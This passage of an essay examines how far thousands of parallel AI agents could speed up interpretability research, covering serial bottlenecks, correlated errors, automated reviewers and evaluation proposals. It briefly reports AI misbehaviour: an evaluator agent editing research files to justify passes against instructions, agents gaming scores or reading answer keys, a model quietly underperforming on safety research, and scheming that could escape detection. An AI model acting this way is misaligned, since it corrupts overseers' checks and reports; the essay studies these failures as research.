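Under Trammell's ceiling, if a team has 1,000 instances but knows how to use only 200, the other 800 add nothing, whereas under Amdahl's law they would always help a little. But Trammell's ceiling can rise as the technology improves. This has already happened in circuit search, where gradient methods removed the need for ACDC's long sequence of tests.

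Trammell writes about research in general, and AI research in particular, but the obstacles he describes also apply to interpretability. One is serial depth, the number of experiments that must run in sequence because each depends on the one before. More computing power lets a team run more of these sequences at once, but it doesn't shorten them. The search for the indirect-object circuit took four rounds. If each round took a day, a thousand instances would still need four days.

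Coordination is another obstacle, and it can be expensive even for small teams. Instances have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and divide up the promising directions. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a coding benchmark, using two models at two levels of reasoning effort. In each team, a lead agent gave parts of the task to other agents and assembled their results. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four settings. The parts of a program have to fit together, so coordination is probably a bigger problem in coding than in labelling, where instances never need to communicate.

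Instances of the same model also tend to think alike. Trammell says that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Suppose one in 20 approaches to a problem works. If a thousand instances try 100 different approaches between them, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. If they all try the same three approaches, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.

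When instances are labelling features, thinking alike wastes little effort because each instance labels a different feature. It does more harm in an open-ended audit. For example, the agents looking for the origin of a hidden goal mostly searched the same wrong part of the training data.

Trammell also thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New instances can start with the same knowledge and read each other's code and experiment records without years of training. Developers could eventually make a group of instances more varied in its thinking than a group of humans. He thinks switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large, though not unlimited, one-time jump in how many can usefully work at once. He writes that researchers have barely studied how quickly better technology can raise the limit.

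He proposes an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to see at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how much that size changes. Interpretability would suit this experiment because researchers could use the same target model for both easily divided tasks, such as labels, and tasks with many rounds, such as circuits.

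### Two thousand agents and a mouse brain

A recent biology project resembles dividing a large set of ablation results among many AI instances. *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues, 2026) presents an atlas, covering more than 7.7 million cells, of what happens in mouse brain cells after the loss of any of 1,947 disease-associated genes. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes how the company worked with the biotechnology firm PerturbAI and Scripps Research to interpret data of this kind with agents running in parallel.

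According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agents analysed the cells' responses, searched the scientific literature and connected the two. The system then merged their work into a "reasoning atlas", which links genes to cell responses, earlier studies and possible biological mechanisms. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that 1,946 agents took 32 minutes.

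The researchers estimate from assumed reading times that a person would need between several months and a year to go through the same material. A single agent doing the same tasks in sequence would have needed at most about 43 days, which is the total agent time if all 1,946 agents worked for the full 32 minutes.

Dividing the work also seems to have improved the reports. Experts compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written which. In 60 judgments, they preferred the many-agent report 45 times and the single-agent report 10 times, with five ties. In the largest job, the many agents cited over 700 sources, compared with 11 for the single agent. The experts' preferences are encouraging evidence that the agents' work can be assembled well, since they judged finished interpretations rather than separate fragments. But these preferences don't show whether the biology was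 correct.

The 32 minutes also leave out the slow parts of the project. 凤凰网科技 reports that PerturbAI took several months to produce the atlas. If that took 90 days, and one agent would have needed another 43 days to interpret it, then using 1,946 agents made the whole project less than 1.5 times faster. The results are also still only leads. One links the loss of a gene called Dctn1 to cholesterol production and possibly to the degeneration of neurons, and only laboratory experiments can confirm it.

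Interpretability has an advantage here because a team can switch off a feature in a fraction of a second and run thousands of copies of the target model. The team can therefore divide both the reading and the experiments among instances. The slow steps in interpretability are more likely to be those where someone has to see one result before choosing the next experiment.

### Teams of AI researchers

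In each of two studies in 2026, Anthropic had a small group of agents work in parallel on a problem that takes many rounds. The agents, called automated alignment researchers, propose ideas, run experiments and learn from the results. Neither study was about interpretability.

The April study, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, concerned how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

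share recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct answers − weak model's score)

The methods train a strong model on a weak model's supervision, and they are scored by how much of the gap they recover between the weak model's performance and what the strong model would achieve if trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, and a new method gets it to 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

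Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. That would be difficult for this problem. By their own figures, a single training run could take up to two hours, but a thousand agents sharing the 800 hours would have only 48 minutes each. Many of the agents would run out of time before their first result, and hardly any could use one result to plan the next experiment. The nine agents had about 89 hours each, which was enough for many rounds of experiments.

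The study also tested whether varied starting points help. In one condition, each of the nine agents started from a different, loosely described research direction. In the other, all nine chose for themselves. The researchers sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and measured their variety as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *q* log₂ *q*

where *q* is the share of agents working on each family. If nine agents work on nine families, *H* is about 3.2 bits, and if they all work on one, it is 0. Agents without assigned directions soon crowded into a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Agents with assigned directions stayed more varied, improved faster and reached a higher final score.

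But when Claude gave more detailed guidance by writing a large set of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse. The ideas fell into a few families, and many that sounded good didn't work. Agents that had to carry out those ideas spent time on them when they would otherwise have changed course. Writing thousands of interpretability tasks at the start could cause the same problem if the tasks are detailed hypotheses about circuits, because instances could keep working on ideas that the first experiment would have ruled out. It does little harm if each task is to label a feature.

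In the August study, Chen and colleagues had groups of five agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. This time, giving five agents different directions written by human researchers did not improve results. In a larger comparison, 30 runs that each began from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The variety of proposed methods also had no clear relation to success across the ten failures. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic approach.

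The two results conflict less than they seem to. The August agents received specific ideas rather than the loose directions that had helped in April, and they had to implement the idea faithfully before moving on. They had also all read the same survey of earlier methods, which may have pointed them to an approach that already worked, in which case thinking alike would do little harm. The April comparison used only one team of nine for each condition, so its result could be partly luck.

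In August, agents seemed to do better when they could read one another's results. The team of five working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score when it had a shared forum, and 17.1% when Chen and colleagues removed the forum. Each figure comes from a single run. If the effect is real, the agents' tasks were not independent, and running the agents in isolation would have lost part of the benefit of having five.

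The August agents could try many ideas because each method trained for only about 30 minutes. A team typically tested about 150 methods in at most 48 hours, or about 30 for each agent. Chen and colleagues warn that some serious failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. If one experiment took three days, 30 consecutive rounds would take 90 days, no matter how many agents the team had. The same limit would apply to an interpretability team studying how such a failure develops inside the model.

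Both studies show that small groups of agents can make rapid progress on problems with a clear score. Neither varied the number of agents to measure the speedup, so they don't provide a value of *p* or show what the thousandth agent would add.

### Can better instances shorten the serial part?

Amdahl's law treats the serial part as fixed, but a better researcher can get through it faster by choosing experiments that teach more. If the serial part becomes *s* times faster, the formula changes to

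*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*s* + *p*/*N*)

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something close to *s*. It gave AI models eight open-ended machine learning problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run had 40 hours on one graphics processor and could do only one experiment at a time, so a model couldn't use extra hardware and had to learn more from each round to do better.

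They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and took the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. The measure is

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needs to reach a score / processor time the model needs to reach it

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

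Suppose human experts had been choosing the experiments in the serial 5% of a project, and Opus 5.5 took over that job with the same advantage. With a thousand instances on the rest, the speed-up would rise from about 20 times to 44 times. Using ten times as many instances, without choosing experiments better, would leave it at about 20. This is a strong argument that the serial part doesn't set a permanent floor on how long a project takes, at least where it consists of experiments.

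Instances can also think while they wait for experiments to finish. Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to predict results and to set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and it cost 53% more, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so there could be no gain. An instance that could predict a result reliably would not need to run the experiment, but current models have closed only about half of the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows.

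The problems in *TasteVal* were easier to learn from than many in interpretability. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the models could check their progress against a clear measure. When the researchers withheld that measure on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had also not faced this harder version, so 0.54 probably understates how the model compares with them. But, as Goodfire has pointed out, an instance explaining a circuit often has no score to show whether its explanation is complete.

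The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human participants measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In serial work, such a mistake can waste a lot of work because every later round builds on it.

*TasteVal* provides less evidence about finding new concepts, the kind of serial work that most concerned Soares. Among 540 of the models' submissions, none contained a structural component new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the problems may not have required one. The benchmark also gave every participant the problem, so it did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving.

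*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that choice. The study showed six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. Agreement with later papers is an imperfect standard, though, because a model could propose a better approach that nobody published that year.

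## Who checks the results, and can they be combined?

Tan argued in his 2025 talk that the bottleneck in automated interpretability had already moved from running experiments to reviewing the agents' work and deciding whether to trust it. With thousands of instances, the reviewing has to keep up with the experiments, and somebody then has to combine the results into an account of the model.

### How errors add up

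Suppose instances label a million features and 95% of the labels are correct. The other 50,000 are wrong, and nobody knows which ones they are. For someone looking up a single feature, this is a small risk. But an explanation of a behaviour that involves 20 features needs 20 correct labels. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To raise that chance to 95%, each label would have to be right 99.7% of the time. Current labels may be right less than 95% of the time. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that 38% of the labels they checked by hand had failed. If 62% of labels are good, the chance that 20 labels are all good is about 1 in 14,000. However, some of the faults they counted, such as excessive length, wouldn't spoil an explanation.

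Errors may also cluster in a few badly described topics, leaving most explanations entirely right and a few entirely wrong. Average accuracy would be the same if those errors were spread evenly, so a team needs to know where the errors fall as well as how many there are.

An obvious remedy is to have three instances label each feature and go with the majority. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

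3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. But if all three instances make identical mistakes, the error rate stays at 10%. The table adds a case in between, where 5% of the features mislead every instance and the remaining errors are independent.

| Errors | One instance | Majority of 3 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 2.8% | Almost 0% |
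| Half shared | 10% | 5.8% | 5% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% | 10% |

No number of votes can remove the shared errors.

### Do instances make the same mistakes?

Language models share many of their errors, at least on the subjects where researchers have measured this. When 15 models took a multiple-choice test on Colombian law, the ones that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models had the right answer.

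Asking one model repeatedly has a similar limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough estimates of quantities and separated random error, which changes each time the model answers, from error that comes from the question and affects every answer in the same direction. Averaging removes only the random error. Different models also shared much of the error that came from the question, so on one set of questions, averaging 15 models did not reduce their bias at all, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four.

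A standard formula shows how little extra instances add in such cases. If every pair of estimates has errors with correlation *ρ*, then *N* estimates are worth as much as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. At that correlation, a thousand forecasters are worth 1.3 independent ones. Human forecasters typically have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, and at 0.2 a thousand of them are worth about five.

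Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models with shared characteristics. These results may not apply to labelling features, which is a different task from forecasting or answering legal questions. But they weaken Goodfire's suggestion that agents that all reach the same conclusion have replicated it. Disagreement between instances is more informative, because it means at least one of them is wrong or the question is unclear.

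### Rerunning the experiments

Running an experiment is a better check than getting another opinion. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system that reviews interpretability research by running its code. The team tested it on 30 projects. AI agents had carried out 20 of them, half repeating published studies and half exploring open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Human researchers had written the other ten.

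The system makes three kinds of check:

- **Coherence:** Do the conclusions match the results, and does the code do what the plan proposed?
- **Reproducibility:** Does the code run, and does a fresh agent that hasn't seen the report get the same results, to within 5%?
- **Generalisability:** Does the finding hold for at least one new input and one new model?

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Many failures were minor, such as code that crashed because of a missing package, but others undermined the conclusion. One agent studying the indirect-object task reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published answer, as an agent in the circuit tests also seems to have done. Another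 agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but switching it off did only 0.73 times as much damage as switching off random parts. A third calculated its main result from the first 20 examples without saying so.

Human experts applied the same checklists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. The 20 it missed mostly concerned interpretation and scope. For example, an agent presented a neuron's effect on translation as its average effect on several tasks. The comparison is small, since the experts were three of the paper's authors and each project had only one reviewer.

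When the system could read and run the code, it agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. Versions that could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed on about 45% and failed too many projects.

This kind of checking is also easy to divide. The experts averaged 2.2 hours per project, so checking 10,000 circuit explanations would take one person about 11 years of full-time work. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour to check a project by an AI agent, so a thousand copies could check all 10,000 in about five hours.

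In early runs, however, the evaluator sometimes edited the research files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this, and it tended to judge unclear cases favourably. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and ran each evaluation three times, counting an item as failed if any run failed it. This rule makes leniency less harmful but produces more false alarms. If one run wrongly fails 5% of sound items, three independent runs will wrongly fail about 14%. Requiring at least two of the three runs to fail an item raised agreement with the experts to 89.4%. Tan acknowledges that researchers don't yet have the tools to evaluate the evaluators.

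Passing a check is also weaker evidence when agents work towards passing it. The labelling agent that kept rewording its answers to raise its score is a mild example. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) argues that under this pressure, the mistakes that remain will mostly be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

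Human reviewers are not a dependable last resort either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal read a manuscript with eight planted weaknesses. The reviewers found two weaknesses on average, and 16% of them found none.

### A society of 936 AI scientists

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and many others, reports the largest test of AI reviewers so far. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote studies, shared their data and reviewed one another's work. Most of their experiments involved training or probing small language models, according to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), so the subject is close to interpretability. People supplied the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

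One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had disclosed the limitation. The agent editing the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

Reading the code worked much better. While the reviewing was interrupted, the editor examined the code of three waiting papers and within 15 minutes had found a serious problem in all three. In one, the program meant to verify the answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

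Another agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. These tests overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major (49%) and 24 of the 120 they had called minor (20%). A text-only review can therefore suggest what to test, but the referees' labels didn't reliably predict which criticisms would overturn the conclusion.

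The agents were weakest at interpreting results. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. In interpretability, the same mistake would lead agents to conclude that every backup part does nothing. Maier also reports that the agents shared blind spots because many ran on the same families of models. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, a newsletter on AI in science, describes the same problem in a protein design competition, where one team's separate reviewer agent helped but shared assumptions with the agents it reviewed.

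Few of the agents' studies contained new ideas. The clearest comparison is in continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers at major conferences, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, phenomenon or benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. A proposed fix beat the strongest existing method in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. The comparison favours people, since conferences select papers partly for novelty and the agents' studies went through no such selection. But the gap is probably too wide for selection alone to explain.

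A blinded comparison with 202 human preprints found a much smaller difference in novelty, 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and rated the agents' work two points higher for rigour. The raters were two language models that read only the text. There is reason to distrust such ratings, because all 21 text-only judges tested in the preprint failed a basic check with scrambled text. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) adds that the agents still needed human guidance.

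This weakness matters little for most independent tasks, because labelling a feature or testing a known circuit doesn't require a new idea. It matters more if the units are wrong. The agents mostly diagnosed problems in test settings they had built, and a thousand similar agents might document the faults of SAE features without proposing anything better.

### Responsibility for the whole

Dividing a project can also leave nobody looking at the finished product. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety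 and lower costs. Each team had eight programmers and a manager that split the work into eight parts.

The teams' programs usually caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, and about one with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Results on one task, or a model's general ability, are therefore not enough to assume that dividing the work will be safe.

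Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data and, when they discovered harm, less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. The same behaviour appeared in the news task but explained less of the gap.

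Having agents review one another's parts didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat didn't reliably help either. The best remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification before dividing the work, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the complete program, with permission to change any file. The specification did little to make agents test more, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious.

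An interpretability project has no obvious trade-off between safety and profit, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. But an instance that labels one feature has even less reason than those programmers to ask whether the finished account is good. A comparable remedy would be to make one agent responsible for making sure the account predicts what the target model does, and let it redo any label. That agent couldn't assume the others had all tried their best, since OpenAI has found one of its models doing worse work on some safety research without saying so.

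### Finding the right entries

A catalogue of a million correct labels is of limited use until somebody can find the few that are relevant to a question. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find one feature among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT. Each of the 20 tasks names a concept, such as Portuguese, cats or tax filing.

The agent didn't search through labels. It wrote short texts, and a tool returned the features that were most active on them. To find a feature for Portuguese, an agent might write a sentence in Portuguese, the same sentence in Spanish and an English sentence about Portugal, then look for a feature that responds only to the first. After as many rounds as it liked, it submitted one feature, which the researchers compared with a reference feature that experts had chosen. They scored it in three ways:

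- **Rank** measures how prominent the feature is on new texts about the concept. If *r* is its average position among all the features and *r*ₑ is the reference feature's, the score is 100 × 2*r*ₑ / (*r* + *r*ₑ). A feature in 30th place, where the reference is 10th, gets 50.
- **Activation** measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts, including misleading ones. A score of 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.
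- **Steering** measures how much strengthening the feature makes the model write about the concept, or in the language, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest of ten) | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

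The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, but only about half as good at finding ones that change what the model writes. The same gap between input and output affects labels.

Some agents designed good experiments and then misread them. Opus 5 tested a feature for Portuguese with matching sentences in three languages. The feature was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), but Opus 5 submitted it anyway, and strengthening it produced no Portuguese. On another task, though, the same model noticed that a promising cat feature also responded to "copycat" and "catalytic", worked out that the feature was detecting the letters "cat", and rejected it.

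A reasonable choice of feature can still get a low average score. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature did, but the feature scored only 4 for rank because its activations were weak. An SAE can split a concept between several features, so comparing every answer with one reference may penalise reasonable alternatives.

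The searches were also short. Kimi K3 wrote about 39 texts and tested 32 features per concept. A team with a specific question may not need a complete catalogue, because an agent can go straight from the question to a few features.

### Merging and summarising

The entries will sometimes conflict. For example, one instance might label a feature "month names" while another labels it "words about spring". The labels make different predictions about "October" and "blossom", so an instance can resolve the conflict by running both words through the target model and seeing which one activates the feature. Taking a vote among more instances instead would bring back the problem of shared errors.

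This is an advantage over subjects like law. On nearly every question about Colombian law, at least one model gave the correct answer, so a test that could identify that answer would have helped far more than another vote. But the advantage depends on having such a test. The agent that pooled separate audit reports often failed to recognise the correct one, perhaps because a claim about a hidden goal is harder to test than a claim about a word.

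Conflicting descriptions can both be correct. If an attention head does different jobs in different tasks, the catalogue needs to keep both descriptions, each with the conditions under which it holds. A program that resolved the contradiction by merging them into something like "processes names and repeated words" would lose most of the information.

Somebody then has to shorten the catalogue to something a person can read. Suppose an instance can read and summarise 1,000 entries. A thousand instances could cover a million entries in one round, and one more instance could summarise their summaries in a second round. Each round shrinks the material a thousandfold, which makes the work fast but can also lose patterns spread across many entries. If the 1,000 features that each add a little flattery are scattered through the catalogue, each instance will see about one of them and reasonably leave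 it out.

If a team groups the entries by topic, the month feature may go to one instance and the "next in a sequence" feature to another, and neither instance will describe the circuit that produces "April". Grouping features by the strength of their connections would keep these two together, but a feature used in many circuits would then belong in many groups, which makes the job larger.

A summary should at least let readers trace a statement back to its evidence. The 936 AI scientists kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files, so record-keeping on this scale is possible. Such records would also help contain mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a single misleading document changed research agents' conclusions in about half of the cases tested. A wrong label could similarly mislead every instance that relies on it.

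Even perfect records don't guarantee understanding. Torres reports that mathematicians have organised a project to extract a readable proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis from one that a computer has checked but nobody yet understands. Interpretability researchers could similarly end up with a catalogue of correct labels and still not understand how the model works.

Correct results can also support a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people could combine them into overconfident safety assessments. Suppose ten audits find no hidden goal, and each had a 50% chance of missing one. If the audits were independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If they all looked in the same place, the chance is still 50%. Multiplying the probabilities would then be a mistake, even though each audit report was accurate.

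### Testing the account on new predictions

One way around these difficulties is to test the assembled account as a whole, by seeing whether it helps somebody predict the target model. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes a procedure for this:

1. A research agent develops an interpretability method, using one set of prediction tasks for practice.
2. The method analyses the target model once and produces a description of it, such as a set of features or circuits.
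3. A different agent attempts new prediction tasks, both with the description and without it.
4. The method earns a reward for any improvement in accuracy and any saving in computing power, averaged over the new tasks.

Suppose the second agent predicts the model correctly 70% of the time and uses 100 units of computing power without the description. If the description lets it reach 75% with 60 units, the method earns a reward for both the higher accuracy and the lower computing use. The research agent never sees the new tasks, so it can't tailor the description to them.

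The tasks have to take a lot of work to solve by observing the model's behaviour but little work to mark. One such task is to predict which of several training examples would improve the model most. Another is to predict how well a jailbreak that works on some requests will work on others. Under the proposal, about 25 tasks should be enough. The proposal excludes language models as judges because a method optimised strongly enough for the judge's scores would learn the judge's biases instead of explaining the target model.

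This would be a better test of a divided project than average label accuracy. A wrong label would lower the score only if it made a prediction worse, and a missing interaction would lower it even if every label were right. But the score wouldn't identify which of a million entries was at fault, so a team would still need the separate checks.

A high score also wouldn't prove that people understand the model. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that the winning description might not be readable, and the proposal's author agreed. The author gives only a 5% chance that the procedure would lead to a full account of how a network works. He or she gives a 35% chance to a partial account that recovers much of the network's performance, and 25% to a collection of task-specific tools with no systematic insight. The author also gives a 15% chance that methods which only observe behaviour would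 win on every task.

The most serious doubt about the proposal is whether it can detect scheming, in which a model secretly works towards a long-term goal of its own. The author expects the procedure to help distinguish a model that deliberately underperforms from one that simply fails, because the practice tasks already involve finding out what a model can do. But if a long-term goal plays out over texts ten times longer than any in the practice tasks, there is little reason to expect the description to include it. The description could then omit the model's most important goal and still do well on all 25 tasks.
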